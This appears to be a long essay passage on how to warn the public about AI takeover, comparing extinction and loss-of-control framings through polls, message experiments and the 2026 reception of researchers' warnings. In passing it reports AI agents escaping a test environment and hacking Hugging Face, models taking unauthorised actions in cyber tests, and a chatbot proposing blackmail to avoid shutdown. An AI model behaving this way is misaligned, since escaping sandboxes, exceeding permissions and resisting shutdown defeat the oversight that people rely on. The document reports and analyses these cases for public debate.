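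Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't mention humans, though. If the AIs went on to build a civilisation as good as any that people would have built, intelligent life from Earth would have fulfilled its potential even if every human were dead. Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on what the AIs do afterwards, which warnings about death or loss of control don't describe. Two existential catastrophes can also differ in how bad they are for the people who live through them.

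Some writers value self-government for its own sake. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Butterick quotes, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose species has no future beyond what humans allow. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild government that would supply people's needs and pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood. John Stuart Mill later warned that people's abilities would weaken under a perfectly good despot because they would have nothing to decide.

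Richard Arneson takes the opposite view. He thinks democracy is valuable because of its results, so people would lose nothing that mattered by giving up control to an AI that reliably governed better than voters could. But after a worldwide takeover, nobody could check whether the results were better, or do anything if they weren't.

Pettit's argument explains why a comfortable life under AI rule would be a serious loss, but it doesn't show that the loss would be as bad as death. Enslaved people usually had good reasons to stay alive, including the hope of becoming free. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that powerful countries mostly haven't wiped out the weaker ones they controlled, and that most colonies eventually gained independence. A permanent AI takeover would be worse in one respect, because by definition people could never regain their freedom.

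The risks people take for self-government give a rough idea of how much they value it. Someone who would accept a 10% risk of death to avoid permanent AI rule, but no more, is treating AI rule as about a tenth as bad as death. Call that fraction *d*, and let *m* be the chance of dying in a takeover. With death counted as 1, the expected loss from a takeover is

m + (1 − m) × d

*d* is the loss if the AI ruled but everyone lived. Here are three people who all put *m* at 50%. The third counts the loss of humanity's potential, so their *d* covers far more than their own life.

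| What the person values most | *d* | Loss from a takeover | Loss if everyone lived | How much of the loss survival would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Self-government | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Humanity's long-run potential | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.05% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that two people can expect the same number of deaths and still have good reason to stress different things. If speakers should say what worries them most, the first person should talk about death. The third should talk mainly about the lost future, but should also tell people who want to stay alive that they have a 50% chance of dying.

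### Which wordings each speaker could honestly use

Gita, Hugo and Ines are also invented. Each thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but they disagree about the chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity. Gita says 10%, Hugo 50% and Ines 95%. Each thinks that if a takeover did kill more than half of humanity, there is a 50% chance it would kill everyone.

Their overall chance of mass death from a takeover is therefore 2%, 10% and 19%, and of extinction 1%, 5% and 9.5%. In the table, a wording is honest if the speaker believes it and a listener who later saw the speaker's numbers wouldn't feel misled.

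| Wording | Gita (10%) | Hugo (50%) | Ines (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If AI takes over, everyone will die" | No | No | No |
| "AI could kill everyone" | Misleading by itself | Yes, but incomplete | Yes |
| "AI could take permanent control" | Yes, in a short message | Misleading by itself | Misleading by itself |
| "AI could take permanent control, and most people could die" | Only if she adds that most would probably live | Yes | Too weak |
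| "If AI takes permanent control, most people will die" | No | No | Yes |
| "If AI takes permanent control, most people will probably live, but without any say" | Yes | No | No |

Ines is almost sure that an AI takeover would kill most people, but she gives extinction only a 47.5% chance in that case, so even she can't say that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction, so they can make that claim.

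Gita could put "AI could take permanent control" on a poster, because she mainly expects that outcome. In an interview, where she has time to explain, she should also mention deaths, since a 2% chance that most of humanity dies is far too large to leave out. If she said only that AI could kill everyone, people would reasonably assume she expected a takeover to be deadly, when in fact she expects nearly everyone to survive under rulers they can't remove.

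The wording about permanent control and most people dying is close to Paul Christiano's 2026 statement and suits Hugo best. Evan Hubinger's phrase "could kill all humans" fits his own view because his estimate was specifically for extinction.

The word "could" is too vague because it covers both Gita's 10% and Ines's 95%. Soares made a similar complaint about the word "risks". If a car is heading for a cliff, he wrote, it's a bit cowardly to suggest a discussion of gravity risks instead of shouting "stop". Ines should say that a takeover would almost certainly kill most people, while Gita should say that it probably wouldn't and explain why she still wants to prevent it.

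Numbers would remove most of the ambiguity, but they can still mislead. If Hugo says there is a 50% chance that most people die once AI takes over, some listeners will remember only a 50% chance that most people die. He could instead say there is a one-in-five chance that AI takes permanent control, and a one-in-ten chance that it does so and most people die.

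## Message tests and opinion polls

An honest warning can have no effect on the people who hear it. It can also have some effects without others, since believing that a danger is real, worrying about it, supporting a law to prevent it, and acting on it, for example by signing a petition, are separate responses. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver who brought up the killer robots of *Terminator* but was mainly concerned that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He didn't think he could do anything to control the technology.

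Opinion polls measure what people already think. Experiments can show whether a message changes their views, as long as researchers randomly choose who sees which message.

### The test in which existential risk came last

In the message test mentioned in the last section, existential risk was the worst-performing theme. For that test, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

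They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18). This method prevents people from calling everything important, which they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

| Theme | Average result | Other findings |
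|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Did better when the message stressed a risk |
| Children | High | All three messages did well |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Did best among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Strongest response from people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | One message pulled the average down |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

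The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but the detailed results don't quite support that. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did a little better among the youngest adults.

Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could shift its result. The mental health message that did so badly was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, people picked the mental health theme as best and worst about equally often. The wording of the existential risk messages might have affected that theme's result too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

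The larger problem is that some message has to rank last, even if they all work. Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 25% after reading about extinction. Extinction would rank lower, but a quarter of its readers would still sign. Researchers can tell whether a message works only by comparing it with no message, which this test didn't do. The test also recorded what people said would make them act, and nobody had to sign anything.

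None of the six themes was the loss of human control. Trippenbach and colleagues treat extinction and loss of control as nearly the same subject, so their results support talking about jobs or children but don't support warning about lost control rather than death.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The authors know how to test messages, but they also recommend the kind of campaign that organisations like theirs run. But they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see such warnings fail.

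### Three borrowed explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction might not work:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believe.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a story about rapidly improving AI seems unrealistic.
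- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They didn't test these three explanations, which they borrowed from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI. We'd expect this ranking if the explanations were right, but also if people simply thought extinction was unlikely or doubted that a petition could prevent it.

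The explanation about death fits the results worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. When people in focus groups talked about children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose families blamed chatbots for their suicides. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that helped change public opinion. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, the main problem with messages about AI extinction may be the lack of a familiar example rather than the subject of death.

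### When a real incident replaced expert warnings

Some focus groups support this view. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to a script about AI risk, to show how they felt about each part.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced that argument with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

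The incident may not account for all of the improvement, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, the new version openly admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary gives no scores, and focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is.

People in the July groups also supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners for a law requiring an off switch may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone or take control, because concerns about jobs, privacy and harm to children might be enough. We can infer little from this about support for the shutdown that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants, because nobody in these groups had to choose whether to support one.

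### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

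Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's average ratings, compared with the control group.

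| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance alone.

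A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point, which is a modest effect for a few headlines. In the third experiment, the same question on a ten-point scale produced a rise of 0.31, which was not significant after adjustment.

The best evidence that existential headlines distract people is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a slight rise instead, so any distraction is probably small or inconsistent. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

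Reading a few headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the results provide little evidence about whether existential warnings draw funding, expertise or regulators away from present harms. That could happen even if the public worried about both existential risks and present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi define the existential story as one in which AI escapes human control and then causes a catastrophe, so their headlines can't show whether the loss of control or the catastrophe had the effect. They also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report the result in their article.

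### Tests that come closer to the choice

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts, including one specifically about losing control of AI. He asked them how the text had changed their concern about catastrophe and their support for regulation.

| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation |
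|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| An explanation of how AI could take its goals too literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The other two texts, a summary of expert opinion and an analogy about superintelligence, fell between these on both measures. Only about 25 people read each text, so luck could explain the gaps. If all four texts worked equally well, differences this large would still appear about 18% of the time for concern and about 40% of the time for support for regulation. None of the four texts was only about extinction, and the summary of expert opinion mentioned extinction and loss of control together.

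About 80% of Wilson's participants reported being more concerned, and about 80% reported being more supportive of regulation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because asking people whether a text has just changed their mind encourages them to say yes, and a fifth of the participants were his friends and family.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a larger test in which people each read one of eleven texts, including a control. But the question about risk was how likely humanity was to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", so the answers couldn't separate the two outcomes either.

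*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how opinions changed at a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the warning emphasized death. Among 89 attendees, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought the risk should be a global priority rose from an already high 93% to 96%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The study had no comparison event about loss of control, and the attendees had chosen to come.

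### What polls ask about each outcome

Two polls from October 2026 asked Americans about extinction or human control. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran one, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran the other, which The Pulse of NH covered in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on concern about human survival.

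Three older polls are also useful: The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), with 3,008 registered voters; AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), with 1,007 likely voters; and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with 2,000 adults.

| Outcome | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument |
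| Belief | There is a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Belief | There is a "high risk" that people will become unable to decide things for themselves without AI | 62% | The Pulse of NH |
| Worry | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Policy | Potential extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% | Bryson Gillette |
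| Policy | AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop it | 66% | Bryson Gillette |
| Policy | The risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | AI Policy Institute |
| Policy | It is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | Los Angeles Times |

The share of Americans who take extinction seriously seems to range from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. These answers needn't conflict, since someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could truthfully say both that it is unlikely and that it concerns them. Other reports from September, after a series of public warnings, gave figures within this range. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives its figure in the title, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk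 AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see a moderate risk.

In the ABC poll, 62% of respondents feared people "losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI", while 33% feared extinction. This is weak evidence that people fear losing control to AI more than extinction, because the quoted wording sounds more like dependence than takeover. It would cover a person who can't plan a holiday without a chatbot, even if people could still switch the chatbot off.

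The Bryson Gillette poll makes the fairest comparison, because the same people judged both outcomes on the same scale. Extinction was a good reason for 66% of them, as was uncontrollable AI, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. Among people who knew the most about what AI can do, 79% called extinction a good reason and 77% said so of uncontrollable AI. Among those who knew the least, the figures were 48% and 52%. The differences between the two outcomes are too small to favour either message.

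The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, presents the poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and highlights extinction and replacement as top reasons not to build superhuman AI. But all six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, so many people may simply have opposed superhuman AI and agreed with any reason for not building it. The question also didn't measure how likely people thought the risks were. A person could consider extinction an excellent reason not to build something and still think it very unlikely.

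The AI Policy Institute's 84%, which looks like the best result for a message about control, is hard to interpret. The statement combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. When the institute made voters choose between policies, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute's report has no matching result for extinction, so we can't tell whether a warning about death would have won more support for the ban.

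### Belief and worry without action

The Argument's poll shows that belief in extinction can have little effect on people's priorities. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as one of their two top issues. Only 6% of voters named it.

That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction was likely and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among all other voters, about 5% named AI. The gap could be somewhat larger because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

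Polls from 2023 show the same pattern. Wilson cites a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of people thought AI-caused extinction was moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more (36%).

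Worry doesn't predict action well either. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about humans losing control of AI. Their own survey of five countries found that 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Despite these similar levels of worry, messages about jobs ranked first in the test of what would make people act, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

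A message about death can still attract a lot of attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a YouTube video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until its maker replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on another detail in the research. It then got 10 million views. People have to watch a video to be persuaded by it, but a view doesn't show that the viewer believed the warning, worried about it or acted on it.

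### Reports from canvassers

People who talk to voters have noticed reactions that polls might miss. One canvasser said in an online discussion that voters were open to the phrase "we could lose control over it", though the canvasser had expected them to say that AI only predicts words or that the industry is a bubble. Voters also responded to the point that AI companies don't know how their own systems work, which let the canvasser bring up a candidate who wanted to hold companies accountable for mass damages.

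The canvasser didn't ask anyone to agree that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment, and thought telling people they would all die soon would only demotivate them.

Another person in the discussion doubted that the voters had understood the phrase as the canvasser meant it. The voters may have been thinking of the companies and governments that already use AI without asking them. The critic compared the canvasser to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are concerned that people keep believing in UFOs.

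Some evidence supports the critic's reading. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns about AI, authoritarian control, which is a fear of other people using AI to gain power, ranked in the top three, along with misinformation and scams. However, a third person in the discussion reported that the people they met often asked whether AI would take over the world but took the threat to jobs more seriously.

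Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, has had success with the opposite approach. At a Berkeley event that The Philadelphia Inquirer covered, he told content creators that when he says "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars and airports, they want to hear more. But those strangers only had to find the conversation interesting, while the canvasser was asking for a vote.

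### A test that would compare the two warnings

None of these experiments compares a warning about extinction with one about loss of control while keeping everything else the same. A suitable test would randomly give people one of four texts:

| | No mention of death | Mentions death |
|---|---|---|
| **No mention of lost control** | "AI is improving quickly." | "AI is improving quickly and could kill everyone." |
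| **Mentions lost control** | "AI is improving quickly and could take power from humans permanently." | "AI is improving quickly, could take power from humans permanently, and could kill everyone." |

The texts should all have the same length, supposed author and explanation of why experts are worried. Researchers should write several versions of each, so that one clumsy sentence doesn't decide the result. This design would show the effect of each warning by itself and whether mentioning death makes a warning about control stronger or weaker.

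Participants should then give separate probabilities for extinction and for a takeover that leaves people alive, say how much each worries them, and choose among policies, including an off switch and a complete halt. To measure action, researchers should offer a real petition and record who signs it. They should also ask people to explain in their own words what "take power from humans" means, which would help settle the canvassers' disagreement. A second survey a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

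The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% support for a policy, researchers would need about 1,570 people per text. Far fewer people usually sign petitions. If one text led 5% of people to sign and another led 7%, detecting the difference would take about 2,200 people per text. Testing four texts would then take 8,800 people, fewer than the 10,800 who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

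## Public warnings since 2023 and how they were received

Public warnings have reached far more people than any experiment. Some have stressed death and others loss of control, but they are harder to compare than texts in an experiment because different people issued them at different times and in response to different events.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention loss of control or explain how AI might cause extinction.

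The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Politicians soon took notice. About a week later, the British government announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud to the European Parliament. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm and "unintended issues of control" but not "extinction".

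Much of this attention may have had other causes. ChatGPT was only six months old, and Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely. The heads of three AI companies had also signed a warning about their own technology, which was news in itself.

In an open letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and none of those three had signed it. The letter also included a request that developers stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, while the statement included no request so specific. The company heads may have objected to the pause and not to the wording, so their choices may not show that a warning about extinction wins support more easily than one about control.

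### The book and the petition of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its title predicts death without a "could" or "might". The book became a New York Times bestseller, but no government adopted the worldwide halt they want.

The publisher's publicity and the authors' existing supporters would have sold some copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* under any title. The first half of the title may also matter as much as the second. "Anyone" means that no country can win the AI race safely, which addresses the worry of people like J.D. Vance about what happens if America stops and China doesn't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Loses Control* would have made the same point.

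The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. It gave as reasons economic obsolescence and disempowerment, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", risks to national security and, last, "even potential human extinction".

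The unusually varied signatories included Hinton and Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. More than 100,000 members of the public also signed. No ban followed, though a US Senate bill proposed one eleven months later.

A long list of reasons helps a petition attract people who agree on little else, but it also hides why each of them signed. Bannon might have cared most about lost freedom and Hinton about extinction. Others might have signed because they admired someone who had already signed.

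### The staff letter of July 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter led with a remedy, asking the US government to support international tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the letter, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

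OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies and countries to "pace" the frontier. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) presents the pauses as partly a response to growing concern in the industry. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests, including the attack on Hugging Face in July, so they might have paused without any letter.

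### Three warnings in two days

On 8 September 2026, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His announcement had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios.

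The rest of his thread was largely about power and who makes decisions. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes it at length. Coxon expected superhuman systems that could "acquire real power and resources". He thought entering the "endgame" was a gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. He was optimistic about coordination between American companies but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

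Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within minutes that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He later added that the risk from present models was low. Financial Express pointed out that the 10% figure was his own, not an official Anthropic forecast.

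Paul Christiano published his statement the next day, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

| | Coxon | Hubinger | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Had just left Anthropic | Senior employee of Anthropic | New director of OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Main outcome | AI "could kill us all" | AI "could kill all humans" | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" |
| Period | By the end of the decade | Ten years | One year; three years |
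| Probability | None given | Over 10% | 4%; 15% |

Hubinger backed Coxon's claim but gave no probability for Coxon's deadline. If he thinks the danger is the same every year, 10% over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030. But he may well expect more of the danger to come early, since he says AI is speeding up its own development faster than Anthropic expected.

Christiano's figures of a 4% risk in the first year and 15% over three years imply that the risk rises to an average of about 6% a year in the second and third years. He described the numbers as a way of stating his beliefs and how big he thought the problem was. They didn't come from a precise model.

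Coxon was the least senior of the three, and his job had been to make models more capable. Hubinger works on alignment full time. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did foundational work on training chatbots with human feedback, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

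A director also has to choose words more carefully than someone who has just quit. One reader of Christiano's statement thought he had softened its tone because of his new role, but still found it stark compared with his earlier writing. This makes it hard to separate a speaker's job from their wording.

### How journalists reported the warnings

Semafor reported Christiano's statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), and quoted his phrase about irreversible loss of control just below it. Someone who saw only the headline would have thought Christiano was predicting extinction, but he had written that most people "could die".

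Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* left out the warning. It quoted only Christiano's milder remark, from the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". The announcement didn't mention loss of control either, so the reporter may never have seen the warning.

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, had written that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but Fortune, where Nolan's article appeared, ended its quotation at "extinction". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) introduced Coxon as someone who had warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control.

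Some readers heard that Christiano was warning about extinction, and others heard that Coxon was warning about loss of human control. Anyone comparing the effects of the two would have to find out which version people had read.

Coxon also talked about control when interviewers gave him more time. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models can't outsmart people to that degree. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027.

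### The charge that the industry imposed the story

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In his view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create things the rest of us can't understand, and calling the technology terribly dangerous supports that myth. He complained that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied only "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

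The history Ball gives doesn't fit his charge very well. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were warning about AI years ago, and neither ran an AI company. Yudkowsky was also giving warnings before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer published in Hindustan Times, says both companies started with a mission to develop AI without catastrophe. The industry seems to have picked up the extinction story from earlier warnings and then spread it to a much bigger audience.

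His complaint about expertise is stronger. Someone who trains language models knows a lot about how companies build them, and Coxon could report what his colleagues believed. But that doesn't make him an expert on whether a superintelligence would spare people. That question depends on arguments about motives, resources and trade that pretraining researchers have no special reason to know. Even Christiano has told readers not to defer to most of his own estimates.

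### The charge of self-promotion

Many critics suspected a commercial motive because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". She also pleaded with investors not to buy shares in a company with such values, a response Anthropic would be unlikely to want from marketing.

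Axios reported that people had widely taken Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. Both readings can't be right about his intentions, and he may simply have said what he thought. Coxon had anticipated the marketing charge in his thread, writing that it was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Business Today, summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, replied more generally that warning people your product might be catastrophic is not an obvious way to sell it.

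That reply is only partly convincing, because investors can also take a warning as a sign that a product is extremely powerful. But a company could have found better ways to advertise its power than a post in which Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, or Coxon's accusation that the company was acting irresponsibly.

The AI investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the danger, it should list the risk in the document that companies file before selling shares. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, quotes him calling this the best test of whether the company was serious. The test is weaker than he suggests, because companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Including extinction would therefore prove little,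 though leaving it out would look bad.

Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the warnings evidently didn't deter investors. They may not have attracted any either, since Nolan had reported in September that the valuation could approach $2 trillion.

Coxon's finances don't support the charge well. He left Anthropic before all his shares had vested, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which his warnings could have made less valuable. In November he called those shares "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him for this, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

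David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, instead accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company shapes for its own benefit, such as expensive tests that small competitors can't afford. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his criticism back to May 2025, when he called superintelligence growing beyond human control a legitimate concern but said people were hyping it far beyond the evidence. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Even if that's true, someone who sincerely wants to warn the public might also hire one.

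Anthropic and OpenAI say their calls for regulation are sincere. Even if Sacks is right that some rules would help Anthropic, the danger could still be real. The accusation also doesn't fit Coxon well, because a temporary ban on improving AI would stop Anthropic as well as its competitors.

### The view that human misuse matters more

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) thinks people using AI to hurt other people are a much greater danger than AI acting by itself. He doubts that AI would kill everyone, arguing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs on their side.

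Soares and others would reject the first reason, because they think a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The second holds only if developers know how to align those other AIs, and Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Franzen's first reason is also not an argument against a takeover without extinction. An AI that valued humanity's existence might keep people safe and still never let them overrule it. Franzen was responding to the claim that AI will kill us all, which is how most people had heard the warning. Someone who had heard only Christiano's phrase about permanently losing control would need a different argument to be reassured.

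Business Today reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way, based on present-day capabilities, for AI to kill everyone. Coxon and Hubinger would probably agree, since they were talking about superintelligence and both said that current models don't pose much danger of extinction.

### What politicians did

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, responded to Coxon's post by promising a bill to ban superintelligence. Within four days, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The Wall Street Journal's explainer from the same week, however, said that none of the many AI bills Congress had seen, including one that would require "kill switches", had gained much traction.

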